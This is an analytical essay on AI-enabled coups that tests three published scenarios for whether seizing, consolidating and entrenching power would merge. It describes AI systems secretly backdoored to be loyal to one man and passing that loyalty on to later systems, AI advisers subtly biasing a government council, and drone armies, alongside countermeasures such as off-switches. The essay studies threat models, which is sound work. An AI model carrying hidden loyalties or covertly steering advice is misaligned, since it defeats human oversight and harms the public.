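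Making control permanent therefore seems to be a separate project from securing it, at least for a ruler who seizes a single country. He still has to choose goals, redirect his army's obedience and deal with foreign powers, and each of these can go wrong after he is safe at home. But he may have a lot of time. A secure ruler of 50 can put off the decision for 20 years at modest risk, and for much longer if his AI finds a treatment for ageing. The two projects could merge for a group that takes over a system somebody else has already entrenched, such as a world government whose armies obey a tested AI guardian, and replaces the guardian's goals with its own. The group would get the copies, the checks and the absence of rivals on the same day. But it would also have shown that someone could change the system's goals, even though the system was built to prevent this.

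## Applying the tests to three published scenarios

People who warn about AI-enabled coups often illustrate them with short invented stories. Forethought has published several, and Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours contains a longer one. Three of these stories suit the tests well because the people in them gain power in different ways. In one, a project head secretly captures an army that others have automated. In another, a chief executive builds his own force, and in the third, a group of executives slowly takes over a government council. The stories were meant as illustrations, so a gap in one isn't necessarily a mistake, but whether consolidation disappears often depends on a detail the story leaves out.

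### The project head and the automated army

In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project under a Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. He does so, and no outside organisation can detect the backdoor. Soon the armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that share this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the machines.

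Reeves meets the timing condition for merging seizure and consolidation, at least in the armed forces, because they bought the machines for their own reasons before he moved. But Forethought doesn't say how many human soldiers are left. Suppose the loyal machines make up 60 percent of the army's strength. By Myerson's formula, with s = 1.5, they would beat the human units about 65 percent of the time if all those units fought. If the machines make up 90 percent, they would win about 96 percent of the time. At 60 percent, Reeves would badly need to win over or disarm the remaining soldiers, and that is consolidation. (He also controls their communications, so they would probably not all fight.)

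In the story, Reeves replaces nobody outside the project and the armed forces. Myanmar's army took power in one morning, on 1 February 2021, and kept control of its own troops. Within days, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff began to strike, and the conflict grew into a civil war that the army was still fighting years later. Reeves would be better placed than Myanmar's generals, since his AI could take over desk work as soon as he had the passwords and signing authority. But it couldn't drive the trains or treat patients without suitable robots, and Forethought mentions only military ones.

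Reeves commands alone, so no partner can turn the machines on him. Whether he really commands them is less certain. The AI adviser that proposed the hidden loyalty is available only to him, and he has other AI systems plant it. Each generation then has to pass the loyalty on to the next. If that works 99 percent of the time, the loyalty has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten generations (0.99^10), but at 95 percent the chance falls to about 60 percent. Reeves couldn't easily check whether the systems are loyal to him, since the only AI good enough to audit them comes from the same project.

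If the generals could switch the robots off, they would be serious challengers again and might end the coup the same afternoon. Forethought recommends building a remote off-switch into autonomous weapons, under human control and independent of the AI's judgement.

Reeves has no domestic rivals in frontier AI, because the government merged them all into his project, but the foreign power that the president was confronting remains. Its leaders may welcome a man who stopped the escalation, or they may wonder who now controls America's nuclear weapons and put their own forces on alert. They probably wouldn't invade a nuclear-armed state, but Reeves would face an international crisis on his first day in office.

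If the machines make up nearly all of the army's strength and obey Reeves, seizing power also consolidates it against armed challengers at home. Winning over or replacing civilians would take longer. Making that power permanent is a separate project, because the robots obey Reeves, who will die one day, and he has given them no lasting goals beyond his orders.

A more careful Reeves might never have surrounded the White House. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that someone with secretly loyal systems could instruct them to obey some orders and ignore others, without seizing the radio stations. The president would remain in office, officials would keep working, and foreign governments would have no new ruler to recognise. Reeves would have given up public authority for a much safer first year.

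### The company with its own robot industry

In another of Forethought's stories, a company's AI systems automate AI research. They then take over office and manual work, replace all the company's employees, and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company brings in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which he uses against key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

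On that day the chief executive has replaced his own workforce, but as far as the scenario says, the country's soldiers and officials are still people. Army units outside the capital have their weapons and a commander or deputy to lead them. The Nigerian majors who attempted a coup in January 1966 lost to an army commander they had missed. The chief executive's factories and data centres also can't move, so the army knows where to find them.

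Foreign governments are in a stronger position against the chief executive than against Reeves. Surviving ministers could ask them for help. If the country has nuclear weapons, the officers who control them don't answer to the company, so the chief executive can't count on those weapons to keep foreign armies out. The story doesn't mention rival AI developers, but they may be weak, since the government was already treating the company as a monopoly.

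His position improves with time, however, because his factories can make more machines while the army can't easily replace what it loses. If his force starts with a strength of 2 against the army's 10 and doubles every month, it overtakes the army after about ten weeks. If it doubles every week, it takes 16 days. Until then the officers can still stop him, and they know their chances are getting worse.

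This interval is a consolidation phase, and its length depends mainly on how many robots the company already has working around the country. If they raise his starting strength to 8, with monthly doubling, the interval shrinks to about ten days. If they raise it to 12, the interval disappears, and his seizure would resemble the capture of an automated army. Forethought mentions a huge industrial base but gives no number of robots, so the verdict depends on the number a reader assumes. A small force of drones in the capital would leave the phases separate, though consolidation could be short.

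The story also depends on very fast progress beforehand. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company could build a robot army quickly and secretly enough to take over only after a really large intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI. With slower progress, the government would have years to notice what was happening. In the story it does notice, but it responds with a monopoly case, which gives the company a warning and time to prepare. Such cases can be slow. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Forethought recommends that officials oversee factories according to what they could produce, not just what they currently make. A government that did this might inspect the company's factories before taking it to court.

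In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) considers company takeovers less likely than takeovers that involve a head of government. The post gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because the company has to get past a government that can see it growing and has the means to stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Because the post assumes that AI obeys its controllers, it also leaves out the danger that Reeves might not control his machines.

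### The council that never needed a coup

Hadshar's story for 80,000 Hours runs from 2029 to 2035. A US company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

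By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company control of 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. According to the council's economic models, blocking the merger would risk economic collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the attempt to block it fails. By 2035 the council's AI, which all runs on Apex technology, is subtly steering decisions towards what the two companies' executives want. The executives could seize control openly but "don't need to".

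This scenario may not involve a seizure of power. Cosimo de' Medici dominated Florence in much this way from 1434 until his death in 1464. The republic kept its constitution and chose its chief officials by lot, but his allies decided whose names could be drawn. His family controlled the city until 1494, when a French invasion discredited his great-grandson and the Florentines drove the family out.

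Apex's three seats give it more than a third of the council's voting power. Suppose the nine members join a coalition in random order, Apex's three always move together, and a decision needs five votes. Apex then casts the deciding votes in three of its seven possible positions in the order, or 43 percent of the time. Paradox's number of seats is unstated, but if it had two, the merged company would hold five of the nine and could pass decisions alone. The merger the president failed to stop may therefore be the closest thing to a seizure of power in the story.

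Biased advice can help Apex win nearly every contested vote, even without a majority. If each of the other six members has an even chance of agreeing with Apex, it gets the two extra votes it needs 89 percent of the time. If its advisers raise each member's chance to 70 percent, Apex wins about 99 percent of the time. Its chance of winning twenty contested votes in a row rises from about 10 percent to about 80 percent, and no single vote has to look suspicious. This calculation assumes that members decide independently, so one persuasive sceptic could make it wrong.

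The executives therefore do most of the consolidation before any open break, unlike in an ordinary coup. Over six years they gain influence over officials, outlast a president who opposes them and make the government dependent on their taxes. If they ever did seize power, AI would have changed the order of the phases, as in Davidson's account of a gradual self-coup, but consolidation would still have taken years.

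The verdict is most affected by the assumption that the executives are as strong as Hadshar says, and this is less clear. Their influence depends on other people believing the advice and acting on it. The council makes the most important decisions about buying military AI, but the story doesn't say whether machines have replaced the soldiers or whom those machines obey. If another council member had equally good AI from an independent source, it might expose the bias in the advice. The executives would then have to seize power from people who had been warned, and the phases would be separate again.

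The claim that they could dictate terms to other nations is even weaker. In the story, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. The United States starts with about a quarter of world output, so this would raise its share to half, which is not quite enough to outgrow the rest of the world in Davidson's model. Other nuclear powers would still have their weapons. China's stagnation is also odd, since it starts its own intelligence explosion only months after Apex.

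To make their influence permanent, the executives of two companies would have to keep agreeing and find successors who did the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that frontier companies could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by filing sweeping patents or shaping regulation. However, a government can repeal a regulation if it is still free to do so. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI might one day enforce agreements permanently, which could let several powers divide resources between them for good. She added that she is generally sceptical of claims about "forever".

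### The results, and what happens the week after

| | Reeves and the army | The company with robots | The Apex council |
|---|---|---|---|
| People replaced by the day of the seizure | AI researchers and many soldiers | The company's own staff | Many workers and some officials, but there is no clear day |
| Who commands the AI | Reeves, if the hidden loyalty works | The chief executive | Formally the council, in practice Apex and Paradox |
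| Challengers inside the state | Remaining soldiers, officials, anyone with an off-switch | Most of the army and the surviving government | Other council members, the president, courts, voters |
| Rival AI holders | None at home | Probably weak | Other US developers, under the same council |
| Foreign states | Can stay independent but probably can't reverse the coup | Can help the army and the old government | Can expose the bias or form a bloc |
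| Still to build | Civil administration and robots for other work | A force that can hold the whole country | Open control of the army, if they ever want it |
| What permanence needs | Lasting goals, a successor or longer life, security abroad | The same, after winning at home | Lasting agreement among the executives, security abroad |
| Verdict | Seizure and consolidation merged against armed opponents, permanence separate | Separate, with consolidation possibly short | Reordered, perhaps with no seizure |
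| Assumption that would change it | Human units keep much of the army's strength | Millions of company robots already work across the country | Other council members have equally good independent AI |

Both coup stories end on the day of the coup. A week later, somebody would have to pay the army's suppliers, answer the foreign embassies and tell provincial governors whose orders count. Reeves promises a "more rational governance structure", but nobody in the story has to agree to it. The chief executive calls himself acting head of state, which leaves open who is next in the legal line of succession and whether the army has found that person.

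Hadshar's story covers six years but doesn't mention the American elections due in 2030, 2032 and 2034. In the interview she described how elections might continue without mattering much. Biased AI would help party insiders choose candidates acceptable to the technology companies, and the candidates would compete over who offered the best state payments. She also agreed that manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while if AI took over office jobs first. In that case, a strike by electricians in 2032 would be harder for Apex to handle than a sceptical president.

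*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it also has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation would fail. Hadshar explains this for the president and public opinion, but not for courts or elections. In the two coup stories, Forethought explains why the government can't stop the coup, but not why nobody could undo it later.

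### Common errors in judging such scenarios

Some readers assume that automation is complete from the start, even when people still repair and supply the machines and guard the nuclear weapons. One sign of this error is a story in which nobody could ever refuse an order. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a post about how autocrats might use AI to watch or replace their subordinates, argues that such systems will still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future.

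The post also describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Plans are even weaker evidence of what machines have replaced. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The announcement alone is not enough reason to assume, in a story set in 2029, that this has happened, and even if the plan succeeded, agents would not be running the other half.

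Another mistake is to count capability as force. A superintelligent system may design excellent weapons, but it can't stop a battalion until somebody builds them or it takes over existing ones. Amadori and colleagues come close to this error with their "snap coups", since a backdoor in an AI system gives control of an army only if the army depends on that system. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that acts against its owners, though, and a usurper with legal authority over the machines would have an easier time. To spot the mistake, a reader can cross out every mention of the AI's intelligence and see what remains that could stop the army. In the chief executive's case, that is a few thousand drones and an unknown number of robots.

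An author who treats one country as the world usually moves from the fall of a capital to the future of humanity within a sentence or two, without naming another government. Forethought is more careful and treats world control only as a possible later result. Confusing the two outcomes can also lead readers to mistake an estimate of one for an estimate of the other. nonplus's 23 percent estimate is for control of humanity's future, so it would be wrong to quote it as the chance of a coup in the United States, which could happen without leading to world control.

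The last mistake is to treat a short consolidation phase as no consolidation at all. Readers can easily make it because scenarios often date every step before the coup and then jump to a settled regime. A reader should ask what the most dangerous surviving opponent was doing on the second day. If every opponent had already lost the means to act, the phases did merge, even if a few hours of confusion followed. But if the chief executive needs 16 days to outgrow the army, he has a consolidation phase, and 16 days is long enough to lose power. Kapp and the Soviet plotters of 1991 both lost it in less than a week.
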